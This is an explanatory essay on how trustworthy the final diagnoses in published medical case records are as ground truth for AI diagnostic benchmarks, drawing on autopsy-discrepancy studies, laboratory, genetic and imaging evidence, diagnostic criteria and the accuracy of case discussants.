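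Many doctors preferred another explanation. Hospitals were performing fewer autopsies, and if doctors requested them mainly for puzzling deaths, the autopsied cases would have become harder to diagnose over time, which could have hidden real progress in diagnosis.

Shojania, Burton and colleagues (2003), in *Changes in Rate of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*, tried to separate improvement in diagnosis from the effect of selecting which deaths to autopsy. They collected 53 autopsy series covering 40 years, in which the median rate was 23.5% for major errors and 9.0% for class I errors. They measured selection by the share of deaths each hospital autopsied, since a hospital that autopsies a smaller share may be selecting more heavily. They then used a regression model, which also adjusted for country and kind of patient, to estimate how the error rate changed over time among hospitals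 with the same autopsy rate.

By this estimate, major errors fell by 19.4% per decade. At that pace, the error rate after four decades would be about 42% of its starting value (0.806⁴). But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 33.8% per decade, so the rate after four decades could be anywhere from 19% to 93% of its starting value. Diagnosis has probably improved, but the estimate is too imprecise to show by how much.

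The model also estimates error rates for a US hospital around 2000. If the hospital autopsied 5% of its dead, it would find major errors in 24.4% of those autopsies. If it autopsied everyone who died, it would find major errors in 8.4% and class I errors in 4.1%. *Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) nevertheless calls the effect of selection modest, and cites prospective studies in which doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would surprise them. The gap between 8.4% and 24.4% looks more than modest. Doctors may be poor at predicting surprises in individual cases and still, on average, refer more of the puzzling deaths for autopsy.

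The 8.4% is an extrapolation, and hospitals that autopsied nearly everyone who died have reported higher rates. *Questionnaire study on the utility of autopsy case conferences* cites figures for emergency and intensive care patients. Class I or II cases made up 19% where 97% of the dead had an autopsy, and 31.7% where 53% did. Rodrigues and colleagues mention a Swedish study with autopsies in 96% of hospital deaths, where doctors had the cause of death wrong in 30%. These patients may not resemble those of an average American hospital in 2000, but 8% is better read as a low estimate for people who die in hospital than as a typical one.

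### Why later studies range from 10% to over 50%

More recent results vary widely. Marshall and Milikowski (2017), in *Comparison of clinical diagnoses and autopsy findings*, reviewed six years of autopsies and found that nearly 10% revealed something previously unknown that could have influenced treatment or survival. Figures from other series are much higher.

| Series | Patients | Class I | Classes I and II |
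|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | 300 patients, Boston, 1960 to 1980 | 10% | 22% |
| Early and colleagues | 96 adults, North Carolina, 2015 to 2018 | 16% | 27% |
| Nevondo and colleagues | 152 adults and children, Pretoria, 2013 to 2018 | 30% | 34% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 31 children in intensive care, Brazil, 2004 to 2014 | 35% | 42% |
| Driessen and colleagues | 32 adults with sepsis, Netherlands, 2012 to 2017 | 13% | 55% |
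| Franco and colleagues | 82 adults and children, Colombia, 2015 to 2019 | 35% | 57% |

Much of the spread comes from what researchers count. Marshall and Milikowski's 10% corresponds roughly to class I alone, so it should be compared with the 16% from North Carolina rather than the 27%. The definition of class I also varies. Under the original rule, 35.4% of the Brazilian children fell into it. Some researchers have proposed moving patients to class II if their doctors had no time to reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment. That change would cut the class I rate to 12.9% but leave the total for both classes at 42%.

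The studies' patients differ even more than their definitions. All the Dutch patients died within 48 hours of entering intensive care, which left little time for tests. In North Carolina, the pathologists found major discrepancies in 18 of 39 unexpected deaths (46%) but in only 8 of 57 expected ones (14%). *Clinico-pathological discrepancies in the diagnosis of causes of death in adults*, a study from Mozambique, points out that hospitals with fewer tests available also miss more diagnoses. In Colombia, 17 of the 82 patients had no disease on file, only a symptom, a sign or an abnormal result, so some of the disagreements in the table are missing diagnoses rather than wrong ones.

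Finally, several of these series are very small. With 13 major discrepancies among 31 children, the 95% confidence interval for the discrepancy rate is roughly 26% to 59%.

The American figures are the closest match for the Case Records, but even these are probably too high. Shojania notes that most patients never have a definitive test, and that many diagnoses rest on a doctor's impression and a few basic laboratory results. The final diagnosis in a published record usually rests on much more evidence. The autopsy studies also often score the cause of death, while a case record usually names the disease that explains why the patient fell ill. These can be very different, as they were for the girl with leukaemia.

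### How far the autopsy itself can be trusted

Pathologists usually know what the doctors thought. At the Dutch hospital, the treating doctor filled in a form with the patient's known diseases and the presumed cause of death, and the pathologist could also open the hospital record. Driessen and colleagues nonetheless describe the doctor's and pathologist's diagnoses as independent. In North Carolina, pathologists who had reviewed the medical record and the autopsy findings also completed the form used to judge the doctors.

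Knowing the clinical history helps pathologists decide what to examine closely, such as the aorta in a patient who had sudden chest pain. But it also exposes autopsies to the same incorporation bias as biopsies, so some of the discrepancy rates above may be too low.

Autopsies also fail to give an answer more often than the published rates suggest, since researchers tend to exclude those cases. Rodrigues and colleagues excluded seven of 38 autopsies (18%) because the report gave no firm cause of death. Nevondo and colleagues analysed 152 of 267 autopsies, excluding the rest for reasons that included uncertain cause of death, missing records and forensic cases. Franco and colleagues excluded bodies whose tissues had begun to break down. Discrepancy rates from such studies therefore describe only the cases in which the autopsy gave a usable answer.

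Pathologists also make mistakes. In 2012, Douglas Murken and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published *Autopsy as a Quality Control Measure for Radiology, and Vice Versa* in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. They studied 179 patients who died in 2008, had an autopsy, and had imaging in the month before death. In their results, as cited by the Queen's University Department of Medicine, the radiologist was wrong in 201 of 729 diagnoses, while in 32 cases the radiologist was right and the pathologist was not.

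Most of the 201 discrepancies were of little consequence or reflected the known limits of the scan, according to Nafziger (2012) in *AJR: 'Old-fashioned' autopsy could serve as useful corrective for high-tech radiology*. Only 18 were clinically important mistakes by the radiologist, and the researchers put the radiologic error rate at about 3.3%. The 32 mistakes in the autopsy findings may be just as minor on average. Nafziger's example is a goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland, that the autopsy report put on the right side of the neck instead of the left.

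Thirty-two mistakes against 729 diagnoses is about 4%, but this is not an error rate for autopsies in general, because the study could only detect mistakes that a scan can reveal. These include writing down the wrong side or overlooking a large mass, but not misreading a slide, and pathologists can disagree about autopsy slides just as they do about biopsy slides.

Most comparisons of diagnoses with autopsies could not detect autopsy errors, because they assume that the autopsy is right. *A Comparative Study of Intravital CT and Autopsy Findings* compared CT scans with autopsies after 510 deaths from injury and found a discrepancy in 24.7%. If the scan showed an injury that the pathologist had not recorded, the researchers counted it as a false positive for the scan, although the pathologist might have missed the injury. When radiologists reread the scans, the discrepancy rate fell to 17%,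 so a good part of the original disagreement came from how the scans had first been read.

Franco and colleagues treat the doctors' diagnosis and the autopsy as two fallible judgments about the same patient, and report only how well they agree. The kappa was 0.30, well below the kappas for pathologists who read the same breast or skin slides.

When a pathologist finds a ruptured aorta or a cancer throughout the liver, the diagnosis is about as certain as any in medicine. An autopsy-based diagnosis deserves less confidence if the pathologist had to choose between several possible causes of death, or if the supposed disease leaves no trace in the body. Its reliability also depends on the quality of the autopsy. Shojania and Burton complain that autopsy reports often arrive late and leave the diagnostic question unresolved, and they suspect that pathologists are losing the skill as they perform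 fewer autopsies.

### Records that end without an autopsy

US hospitals autopsied 41% of the patients who died in 1964 and 22% in 1975, according to *The autopsy* (1978). By 1994 the rate was below 6% for deaths that no coroner or medical examiner had to investigate. Hospital accreditors stopped requiring a minimum autopsy rate in 1970, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying directly for autopsies in 1986. Many doctors also came to think that modern tests had made autopsies unnecessary.

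Recent autopsy rates at individual hospitals are similarly low. The North Carolina hospital autopsied 6% of its dead in 2017, and a teaching hospital in Kingston, Ontario, autopsied about 7% in the mid-2010s. Driessen and colleagues report a rate of 2.7% for the Netherlands as a whole. Patients who have an autopsy are also unusual. In CDC's *The Changing Profile of Autopsied Deaths in the United States, 1972–2007*, people aged 35 to 64 accounted for 23% of all deaths in 2007 but 54% of autopsied deaths, partly because the count includes forensic cases.

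Nobody seems to have published a count of how many Case Records rest on an autopsy. The Russell Museum says only that biopsy often took its place, and McDuff and colleagues call the diagnoses "pathology-confirmed" without separating the two. Autopsy still appears in the series. In Case 23-2020, the physician Kathy Tran told the audience that doctors need to learn and practise discussing it with families. But most patients in the modern records were alive when their doctors settled the diagnosis, so autopsies probably account for a small minority.

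Shojania and colleagues used a model to estimate how many major diagnostic errors go undetected when hospitals autopsy few of the patients who die. At a hospital that autopsies 5% of 1,000 deaths, the 50 autopsies would reveal about 12 major errors. Autopsying all 1,000 patients would reveal 84. About 72 of the other 950 patients would therefore still have the wrong diagnosis in their charts.

Hidden cases like these also make doctors look better at finding particular diseases than they are. Among aortic dissections (tears in the wall of the aorta) that were eventually recognised, doctors detected 93% before the patient died. Shojania and Burton estimated how many more dissections went undiscovered in patients who had no autopsy, and including them lowered the figure to 82%. This implies about thirteen undiscovered dissections for every seven that doctors missed but were found later. The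 same correction lowered the detection of active tuberculosis from 96% to 83%, and of clots in the lungs from 97% to 91%.

None of these rates applies directly to patients who survived. Survivors should have fewer missed deadly diseases, because patients with those diseases are more likely to die. But slow or mild diseases can stay hidden for years, and an autopsy would miss some of them too. The sleep apnea in Case 36-2008 was discovered late, and no pathologist could have seen it in the man's tissues. The absence of a second disease from a record is therefore weak evidence that the patient had only one. An AI system that names a disease the record missed gets no credit for it, whatever rule the benchmark uses for patients with several diagnoses.

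An undetected disease usually makes the final diagnosis incomplete rather than false. A patient whose biopsy shows lymphoma has lymphoma, even if a clot in the lungs went unnoticed. The error is more serious when the undetected disease caused the symptoms. Shojania describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain. A year earlier, doctors had attributed similar pain to a kidney stone. The emergency physician made the same diagnosis, and the man felt better after two injections and went home. His mother found him dead the next morning, and an autopsy showed a perforated stomach ulcer. Without the autopsy, his chart would have listed a kidney stone as the final diagnosis, supported by a matching history and a good response to treatment.

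## Diagnoses settled without tissue

Doctors settle many published diagnoses without a biopsy or an autopsy, but usually on firmer evidence than the emergency physician had for the kidney stone, which was a plausible history and a patient who felt better. The firmest evidence is a laboratory test that measures a poison or identifies a microbe. Genetic variants leave more to interpretation, and images often leave more still. Doctors define some diseases by a list of criteria. They base other diagnoses on ruling out the alternatives, or mainly on the patient's response to treatment.

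For each of these diagnoses, somebody observes a fact about the patient and infers that it explains the illness. The observation is often very reliable, and most of the doubt is about the inference.

### Poisons and microbes

Willett, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *Case 38-2021*, described the 76-year-old woman with lead poisoning. According to the Russell Museum, her urine contained high levels of porphyrins, chemicals the body makes while producing haem, the iron-carrying part of haemoglobin. This and other results suggested acute intermittent porphyria, an inherited disorder of haem production, and her doctors treated her for it for four days. They then realised that lead could cause the same symptoms, and a blood test showed a very high level of lead.

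The porphyrin measurement may have been accurate, but it fitted both acute porphyria and lead poisoning. Lead blocks one of the enzymes that make haem, and so disturbs the same chain of reactions as porphyria does. A more specific test can separate the two by measuring porphobilinogen, another chemical in the chain, because its level rises in an attack of acute porphyria but stays normal in lead poisoning. Doctors have confused the two diseases in other patients as well.

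The doctors based the final diagnosis on the lead measured in the woman's blood, inferring that it was making her ill. At that level the inference is safe. The source of the lead is less certain. Her daughter in India had been providing dietary supplements, and the doctors thought these included traditional Ayurvedic medicines, which often contain lead. The exposure was plainer in *Case No 125* (Fabian, Stadlbauer and colleagues, 2022), which reports a conference at the Medical University of Graz. The patient had spent several days cutting up an old railway bridge six weeks before he entered hospital. An evaluator who asks only for "lead poisoning" can ignore the source, but one who also asks where the lead came from is relying on the doctors' inference.

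The mpox record, *Case 24-2022* (2022), separates the clinician's suspicion from the laboratory's confirmation. A 31-year-old man had ulcers, severe rectal pain and a spreading rash. Drugs for syphilis, herpes and other infections had not helped, and tests for the herpes simplex and chickenpox viruses were negative. He told his doctors that two sexual contacts in Canada had similar illnesses. Nesli Basgoz, an infectious disease physician, thought of a poxvirus, searched online and found a report, posted that same day, of four similar patients in Britain with confirmed mpox (then called monkeypox).

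The Massachusetts State Public Health Laboratory tested swabs from the man's skin and throat by polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. The laboratory found DNA from an orthopoxvirus, the group that includes smallpox, and ruled out smallpox. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a more specific PCR on additional samples and identified the monkeypox virus, West African clade. His blood also contained antibodies that appear early in an orthopoxvirus infection, and he had not recently been vaccinated.

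The laboratories detected viral DNA, and the doctors inferred that the virus had caused the illness. There is very little room for error in that inference, since the DNA came from the sores themselves. Basgoz's judgment decided which test the laboratories ran, but it did not decide the result. If she had been wrong, the PCR would almost certainly have been negative. (Like the discussants in Case 36-2008, she already knew the final diagnosis when she presented the case.)

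Another positive test in the same record needed much more interpretation. The man's blood contained antibodies to the syphilis bacterium, and a second syphilis test was weakly reactive. He had had syphilis fourteen years earlier, and such antibodies usually persist for life, so they could not show whether he had caught it again. The doctors judged that syphilis would not explain the extensive, painful disease around the anus, and left syphilis out of the final diagnosis. The Russell Museum's summary describes all the traditional tests as negative, which makes the case look more clear-cut than it was.

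### What a positive test is worth

A positive result means less when the disease was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient has a certain disease. The test detects 95% of people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of people who do not (its specificity). Among 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease and 95 of them test positive. Of the 900 without it, 45 also test positive. So

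probability of disease after a positive test = 95 / (95 + 45) = 0.68.

Almost a third of the positive results are false, even though the test sounds excellent. If all 140 patients with a positive result take a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's, about 90 of the sick patients and two of the healthy ones will test positive again. A patient who tests positive twice therefore has about a 98% probability of being sick.

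That second step depends on the two results being independent, because two laboratories that test the same contaminated swab can make the same mistake. In the mpox case, the laboratories used different PCR tests and separate samples. The man also had typical sores and sick contacts, so the chance that he had mpox was far above 10% before anyone ran the test, and PCR for a specific virus is usually more than 95% specific. His final diagnosis is therefore about as secure as a diagnosis from tissue can be.

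The calculation matters more for case records than for ordinary practice because editors prefer to publish cases of rare diseases. A doctor who orders dozens of tests for a puzzling patient will probably get a false positive or two, and a single positive test for a rare disease can seem to explain the case. The porphyria diagnosis began in much the same way.

### Genetic variants

Modern laboratories can usually read a patient's DNA accurately, but it is harder to tell whether a particular change, or variant, causes disease. Laboratories put variants into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign, and benign. The class depends on evidence such as how common the variant is in healthy people, what it does to the protein, and whether relatives with the variant also have the disease. American guidelines from 2015 use "likely" to mean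 more than 90% certain, which allows for some mistakes.

Laboratories revise their classifications of genetic variants as evidence accumulates. Mersch, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing*, followed the variants one company reported among 1.45 million people between 2006 and 2016. The company later changed the clinical category of 61 of the 9,112 variants (0.7%) it first classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. It also reclassified 2,048 of 26,670 variants of uncertain significance (7.7%), about 91% of them to benign or likely benign.

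A diagnosis that rests on a pathogenic variant in a well-studied cancer gene is unlikely to be withdrawn. The 0.7% is probably an underestimate, though, because a laboratory can correct a variant's classification only when new evidence arrives, which may never happen for very rare variants. Classifications in other genes have been less reliable. *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) studied hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, and found several patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, whose reports had called a variant pathogenic when it was harmless and fairly common among Black Americans. The earlier studies had compared patients with too few healthy people of African descent to show how common these variants were.

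Even a pathogenic variant may not be the cause of the patient's illness. Most people who carry a variant for acute intermittent porphyria never have an attack. If the woman with lead poisoning had carried one, a genetic test would have seemed to confirm a wrong diagnosis of porphyria, and perhaps nobody would have measured her lead level.

When a laboratory reclassifies a genetic variant, it sends a corrected report to the doctor who ordered the test. It has no reason to notify the journal that published the case, let alone the people who built a benchmark from the journal's articles. Evaluators would have to look up the variant's current class themselves for any record that ends in a genetic diagnosis. This is one of the easier checks, since public databases list the classes.

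### Images

A radiologist has to identify the shapes on a scan, which is sometimes easy. The Russell Museum describes a 37-year-old man with fevers, bacteria in his blood and possible lesions in his liver. A further scan at Massachusetts General Hospital showed a dense foreign object in his pancreas, which was a fish bone. A surgeon cut the bone in two and removed both pieces, which confirmed the radiologist's finding.

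Few images get a check like that, and some don't show what doctors most need to know. Another patient, aged 27, had a long nail in his eye after an accident with a garden trimmer, and CT could not show whether it had pierced the internal carotid artery. His doctors found out by removing the nail with two surgeons standing ready, and he did not bleed.

The Pittsburgh comparison of scans with autopsies found that radiologists had an error rate of about 3.3%. That figure covers all sorts of findings in patients who later died, so it is a poor guide to the scans that settle diagnoses in published cases. A scan that shows a fish bone is surely more reliable than average, but one that shows white spots in the brain is less reliable, because migraine, ageing and damaged small vessels can all cause them. For findings like these, doctors need further rules about what counts as the disease.

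### Diseases defined by criteria

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. No single test establishes MS in a living patient. Neurologists use the McDonald criteria, whose 2017 version requires damage in at least two typical places and evidence that it occurred at different times. One scan can show both if some damaged spots take up an injected dye, which marks them as new, and others do not. Certain antibodies in the spinal fluid can replace the evidence about time. The doctor must also judge that no other disease explains the findings better.

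That last requirement depends on the judgment that the rest of the list was meant to limit. *Incidence of multiple sclerosis misdiagnosis in referrals to two academic centers* (Kaisey, Solomon and colleagues, 2019) covered 241 patients who arrived at two Los Angeles hospitals with an established diagnosis of MS. Specialists there concluded that about 18% did not have it. Migraine was the most common alternative, and many of the misdiagnosed patients had symptoms or scans that were unusual for MS.

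Referred patients are not a fair sample, since some were referred because somebody doubted the diagnosis. The 18% also reflects one group of doctors' opinion of another's diagnoses, with no autopsy to show who was right. It would be too high an error rate to assume for a record that a specialist hospital has written up at length. But it shows that published criteria don't prevent mistakes when doctors apply them to patients the criteria were not designed for, and case records are full of unusual patients.

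The McDonald criteria for multiple sclerosis (MS) also change, as the criteria for myeloma have. The 2024 revision no longer requires evidence that the damage occurred at different times, so some patients who narrowly missed an MS diagnosis under the 2017 criteria now qualify for one.

Psychiatric diagnoses depend even more heavily on criteria. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, defines schizophrenia by five kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech, very disorganised or catatonic behaviour, and "negative" symptoms such as a loss of emotional expression. A patient needs at least two of the five for most of a month, including at least one of the first three. Signs of the illness must last six months and must have impaired the patient's life, and the doctor has to rule out drugs, other medical conditions and mood disorders. Someone who has had the same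 symptoms for only four months has schizophreniform disorder, and the diagnosis changes to schizophrenia if the symptoms last two more months.

In *Diagnostic Shifts During the Decade Following First Admission for Psychosis*, Bromet, Kotov and colleagues (2011) followed 470 people on Long Island for ten years after their first hospital admission for psychosis. They reviewed each diagnosis at the start, six months, two years and ten years. About half of the patients' diagnoses changed at some point. Schizophrenia accounted for 30% of diagnoses at the start and 50% at the end.

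Most of the changes were from other diagnoses to schizophrenia, and around nine in ten of the patients who began with schizophrenia still had that diagnosis ten years later. A final diagnosis of schizophrenia in a case record is therefore fairly safe, but a less specific psychosis diagnosed after a few weeks in hospital is more provisional. Some of these patients' illnesses did change over time, so a changed diagnosis does not always mean the first one was a mistake by the standards of the day. The effect on benchmarks is small, since only ten of the 302 records that McDuff and colleagues used were psychiatric.

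A diagnosis of lead poisoning is wrong if the lead isn't there. It is much less clear what would make a diagnosis of schizophrenia wrong, unless a doctor misapplied the diagnostic criteria or the patient's later history no longer fits them. An evaluator can fairly test whether an AI system applies the criteria as experienced psychiatrists do, but this measures agreement with psychiatrists rather than whether the diagnosis is correct.

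### Ruling out the alternatives

*Case 30-2020* (Edelman, Butala and colleagues, 2020) describes the man with the fatal shortage of potassium. His doctors recorded an abnormal heart rhythm and measured the potassium in his blood, but they knew about the licorice only from his family. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the family told them he ate one or two large packages of soft sweets a day.

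Real licorice contains glycyrrhizin, which blocks a kidney enzyme that normally inactivates the hormone cortisol. Cortisol then acts on the kidney much as another hormone, aldosterone, does, so the body retains salt and water and loses potassium. The doctors knew this mechanism, and further tests had ruled out other explanations. "We had no other clear cause", one doctor said in the account by Advisory Board (2020), a healthcare research firm.

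The low potassium was measured and the eating habits were reported, but the link between them was inferred. The inference is a good one, since the US Food and Drug Administration warns that eating two ounces of black licorice a day for two weeks can disturb the heart rhythm of someone over 40, and this man had probably eaten more than that for three weeks. But a man who lives on sweets may also get very little potassium from his food. Advisory Board calls him generally healthy, while the Russell Museum mentions past heroin use and untreated hepatitis C, complications that an argument from exclusion has to address.

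When doctors reach a diagnosis by excluding other causes, their confidence is limited by the chance that the true cause was never on their list. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any tests they give licorice a 40% chance of being the cause, all the other causes they can think of a combined 50%, and causes they have not thought of 10%. If tests then eliminate every other cause on the list, the probability of licorice rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. Further testing for the listed causes cannot raise it, because the remaining 20% belongs to causes nobody considered.

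Positive evidence can support a diagnosis made without tissue. *Liquorice Intoxication Can Lead to Cardiac Arrest!* (Attou, Redant and colleagues, 2020) describes a 45-year-old man treated in Brussels whose potassium was 1.65 mmol/L, less than half the lower limit of normal. He had been drinking an alcohol-free version of pastis, an aniseed drink, to cut down on alcohol. His aldosterone was normal and his renin, a related kidney enzyme, was low. That pattern fits liquorice well and counts against a gland that makes too much aldosterone. But Attou and colleagues say only that the drink "likely" contained a significant amount of liquorice.

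Measuring the poison itself is better still. Krone's *Man Drinks Kratom Tea and Suffers Cardiac Arrest*, a report in an Austrian newspaper, describes a 22-year-old in Innsbruck whose heart stopped twice. Routine drug tests found only fentanyl, which he had received as a painkiller. He then mentioned drinking tea made from kratom, a tree whose leaves contain the drug mitragynine, and a targeted test found 500 micrograms of it per litre of plasma. The average in 156 deaths linked to kratom was 398. He survived a level above that average, so the level alone can't prove what stopped his heart. His doctors also relied on exclusion, having found no other serious illness.

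Some evidence on how well diagnoses by exclusion hold up comes from Stone, Smyth and colleagues (2005). Their *Systematic review of misdiagnosis of conversion symptoms and "hysteria"* pooled 27 studies of patients whose doctors had found no neurological disease to explain their paralysis, seizures or similar symptoms. Follow-up revealed a disease that explained the symptoms in 29% of patients in studies from the 1950s, but in only 4% in studies from the 1970s onwards. Stone and colleagues suspect that better studies account for much of the fall. The 4% rate suggests that careful doctors can exclude disease quite reliably, at least where they know the alternatives well.

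### Response to treatment and later course

Case records often report that the patient got better, and readers naturally take this as support for the diagnosis. It usually supports it less than it seems to. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. On a certain drug, 80% of people with the disease improve, but so do 50% of similar patients without it, because some illnesses pass by themselves and some drugs relieve many conditions. If the patient improves,

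probability of disease = (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62.

The improvement raises the doctor's probability from 50% to 62%. Failure to improve would have been more informative, because it would have lowered the probability to 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%.

The man in Case 36-2008 felt better overnight on prednisone, but steroids suppress many kinds of inflammation, and Wegener's granulomatosis often responds to them too. If it responds as often as giant-cell arteritis does, his improvement doesn't help distinguish the two, and the diagnosis of giant-cell arteritis has to rest on the tissue and the other findings. In the lead poisoning case, before anyone suspected lead, doctors had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder based on the woman's past domestic abuse, and anti-anxiety medication helped her. She may well have had the disorder, but her response to the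 medication was not evidence about whether she also had lead poisoning.

Mpox usually clears up without specific treatment. The patient in *Case 24-2022* started intravenous acyclovir, a herpes drug, when he was admitted to hospital, and by the ninth day all his sores had scabbed and fallen off. Without the PCR result, a doctor could easily have credited the acyclovir with his recovery and diagnosed unusual herpes.

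Improvement is stronger evidence when it follows the removal of a suspected cause and few other things would produce it. According to *An Unusual Case of Licorice-Induced Hypertensive Crisis*, doctors can run specific tests for licorice poisoning, but they can also watch whether the symptoms resolve once the patient stops eating licorice. The man in Case 30-2020 died before anyone could make that observation. The woman with lead poisoning provided partial evidence of this kind. Six weeks after treatment to remove the metal, her pain was gone and her thinking was better, but the lead in her blood was still high.

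Following patients for years, as the psychosis study did, would test a diagnosis much more severely, but journals publish case records sooner than that. NEJM published the mpox record on 15 June 2022, within weeks of the man's illness. Such a short follow-up would matter a great deal for a first episode of psychosis, though it hardly matters for a virus identified by its DNA.

### Combining tests, and counting them twice

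Doctors rarely rely on one kind of evidence. When researchers have no single test good enough to serve as the reference standard, they sometimes write down a rule for combining several, called a composite reference standard. The choice of rule makes a large difference. Take two tests, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, whose errors are unrelated, and patients with a 10% chance of disease:

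| Rule for saying the disease is present | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance that a patient who meets the rule has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive (only one used) | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| At least one of two is positive | 96% | 90% | 52% |
| Both are positive | 64% | 99.8% | 97% |

The lenient rule finds nearly everyone with the disease, but almost half of the patients it diagnoses don't have it. The strict rule is right about nearly everyone it diagnoses but misses over a third of people with the disease. The strict rule is clearly better for establishing ground truth, because an evaluator can leave out the uncertain patients, while a hospital has to treat them.

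Doctors in published case records seldom follow a fixed rule when they diagnose without tissue. They combine a scan, a blood test and a good response to treatment as seems sensible for the patient, without deciding in advance how much each should count. This may produce better diagnoses than a rigid rule would, but another group of doctors could weigh the same results differently, so the diagnosis starts to depend on expert opinion.

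Combining evidence also makes incorporation bias more likely, because some of the evidence used to settle the diagnosis tends to appear in the case presentation too. For example, the opening section of an MS record might report that a scan shows damage in two typical regions of the brain, some of it new and some old. Those findings meet much of what the McDonald criteria require, and the doctors cite the same scan when they diagnose MS. An AI system that reads the opening section and answers "MS" has matched the doctors' use of the scan, but no later, separate test has confirmed its answer.

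Giving a system the same test result that doctors used to make the final diagnosis does no harm when the result is decisive, but a misleading result can make a worse system score higher than a better one. Suppose doctors followed the scan for all 100 patients, and it pointed to the wrong disease in ten of them. A system that also follows the scan matches every recorded diagnosis and scores 100%, although it is right about only 90 patients. A system that recognises the ten misleading scans and diagnoses all 100 patients correctly scores only 90%.

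The mpox record avoids this problem by withholding the deciding result, as the series usually does. Its presentation ends with "A diagnostic test was performed", and the PCR result comes later, so a reader who answers "mpox" at that point has made a real prediction. Evaluators could sort their cases by whether the text the system read already contained the evidence that settled the diagnosis. This is harder in the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, because the system chooses its own tests and may order the deciding one. If it orders a blood lead level and the result is very high, the diagnosis is then easy, but thinking of lead was the hard part for the woman's doctors too.

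## Diagnoses that rest on the discussant or the treating doctors

A laboratory result settled the diagnosis in the mpox and lead poisoning cases. Some published cases have no such result, and their final diagnosis is what a group of doctors concluded from the available evidence. These cases seem to be rare in the Case Records but are common in some other collections that researchers use to test AI systems, such as the files of patients with undiagnosed diseases.

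The final diagnosis usually rests on the conclusions of the doctors who treated the patient or reviewed the case afterwards, not on the discussant's. Caruso writes in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that the patient's own doctors reveal the actual diagnosis after the discussant has finished. A discussant's mistake therefore does not affect the final diagnosis, which reveals the error.

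### How often discussants are right

*An analysis of diagnostic reasoning in clinico-pathological conferences* (Niebyl, 1967) compared the discussants' diagnoses with the pathologists' findings in the Massachusetts General Hospital conferences published in 1922, 1942 and 1962. Niebyl called a discussant correct only if all the major diagnoses were right, and partly correct if some were.

| Year | Records | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
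|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 154 | 110 (71%) | 25 (16%) | 19 (12%) |
| 1942 | 105 | 43 (41%) | 19 (18%) | 43 (41%) |
| 1962 | 86 | 36 (42%) | 23 (27%) | 27 (31%) |

The later discussants probably faced harder cases. Richard Cabot, Hugh Cabot and Edward Young discussed most of the 1922 conferences, and some of those cases looked straightforward to Niebyl in 1967. She also suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on new laboratory tests. In the heart and lung cases of 1962, discussants who relied mainly on tests were fully correct in 2 of 12 cases, compared with 8 of 16 for those who relied on the history and physical examination. That comparison is weak evidence, since a doctor may rely on tests because the history explains little.

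Niebyl also sorted 49 errors in the heart and lung cases by type. In 22 of them the discussant mentioned the right disease but could not settle on it, and in 14 the discussant never mentioned it. Arnold Relman's published error of 1978 was also an omission, because the correct diagnosis had not occurred to him, according to the Russell Museum.

Niebyl's figures are about sixty years old, and today's discussants may do much better, though Massachusetts General Hospital says only that its guests are "frequently correct". The old figures still show how much the choice of reference diagnosis matters. In 50 of the 86 records from 1962, the pathologist contradicted the discussant's answer at least in part. Buckley and colleagues' rule, which takes the last section containing the word "diagnosis", normally avoids copying the discussant's answer, but it could still do so if a record ended without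 a confirmed diagnosis.

Castleman was talking about discussants when he said that a logical analysis matters more than the correct diagnosis. He could tolerate their mistakes because a pathologist would then correct them. A benchmark that scores only the final answer measures the part of the exercise he considered less important. The journal took a similar attitude when it printed Dr. CaBot's discussion in 2025. In a note that Caruso quotes, the editor told readers that nobody had analysed the discussion for correctness and that any factual errors remained.

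Few of the older records rest on the doctors' opinion alone. Niebyl found that the diagnosis was based on an anatomical lesion, visible to the eye or under the microscope, in 336 of her 345 cases (97%), and a laboratory test may have settled some of the other nine. She had already excluded five records from 1922 that had no pathological comparison. Three were about treatment, one relied on a chest X-ray, and one was a neurological case in which the pathologist had not examined the brain. Her thesis also gives a rough count of autopsies, based on how often the discussant knew that the patient had died. This was true of 150 of the 154 cases in 1922, but only 35 of the 86 in 1962. Nobody seems to have made comparable counts for the modern series.

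In one of the 1922 conferences, the clinician rejected the pathologist's diagnosis. The patient had had a fever, a stiff neck and worsening neurological signs, and the spinal fluid contained far too many white cells. At autopsy the pathologist found a single tubercle, a lump of tissue caused by tuberculosis, in the cerebellum, but no meningitis. The clinician replied that one tubercle could not explain the spinal fluid, so the patient must also have had tuberculous meningitis. He may have been right, since the pathologist could have missed a mild inflammation invisible to the naked eye. An evaluator would have to choose between the clinician's inference and the pathologist's negative finding, either of which could be wrong.

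### Who chooses the cases and writes them up

Richard Cabot, the first editor of the Case Records, was an internist according to the Russell Museum, so the museum's claim in the same account that the editor has always been a pathologist at the hospital can't be quite right. The claim does fit the two most recent editors, Nancy Lee Harris and Eric Rosenberg. Niebyl thinks that clinicians rather than pathologists chose the cases in 1922, which would explain why the pathologist occasionally had no answer.

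According to Proto, Rosenberg and his deputies meet once a week to choose a case. Doctors at the hospital propose some of the cases, and Rosenberg sometimes asks for one on a current topic. Having a pathologist in charge probably makes the final diagnoses more reliable, since he can judge whether the evidence for each is strong enough to print.

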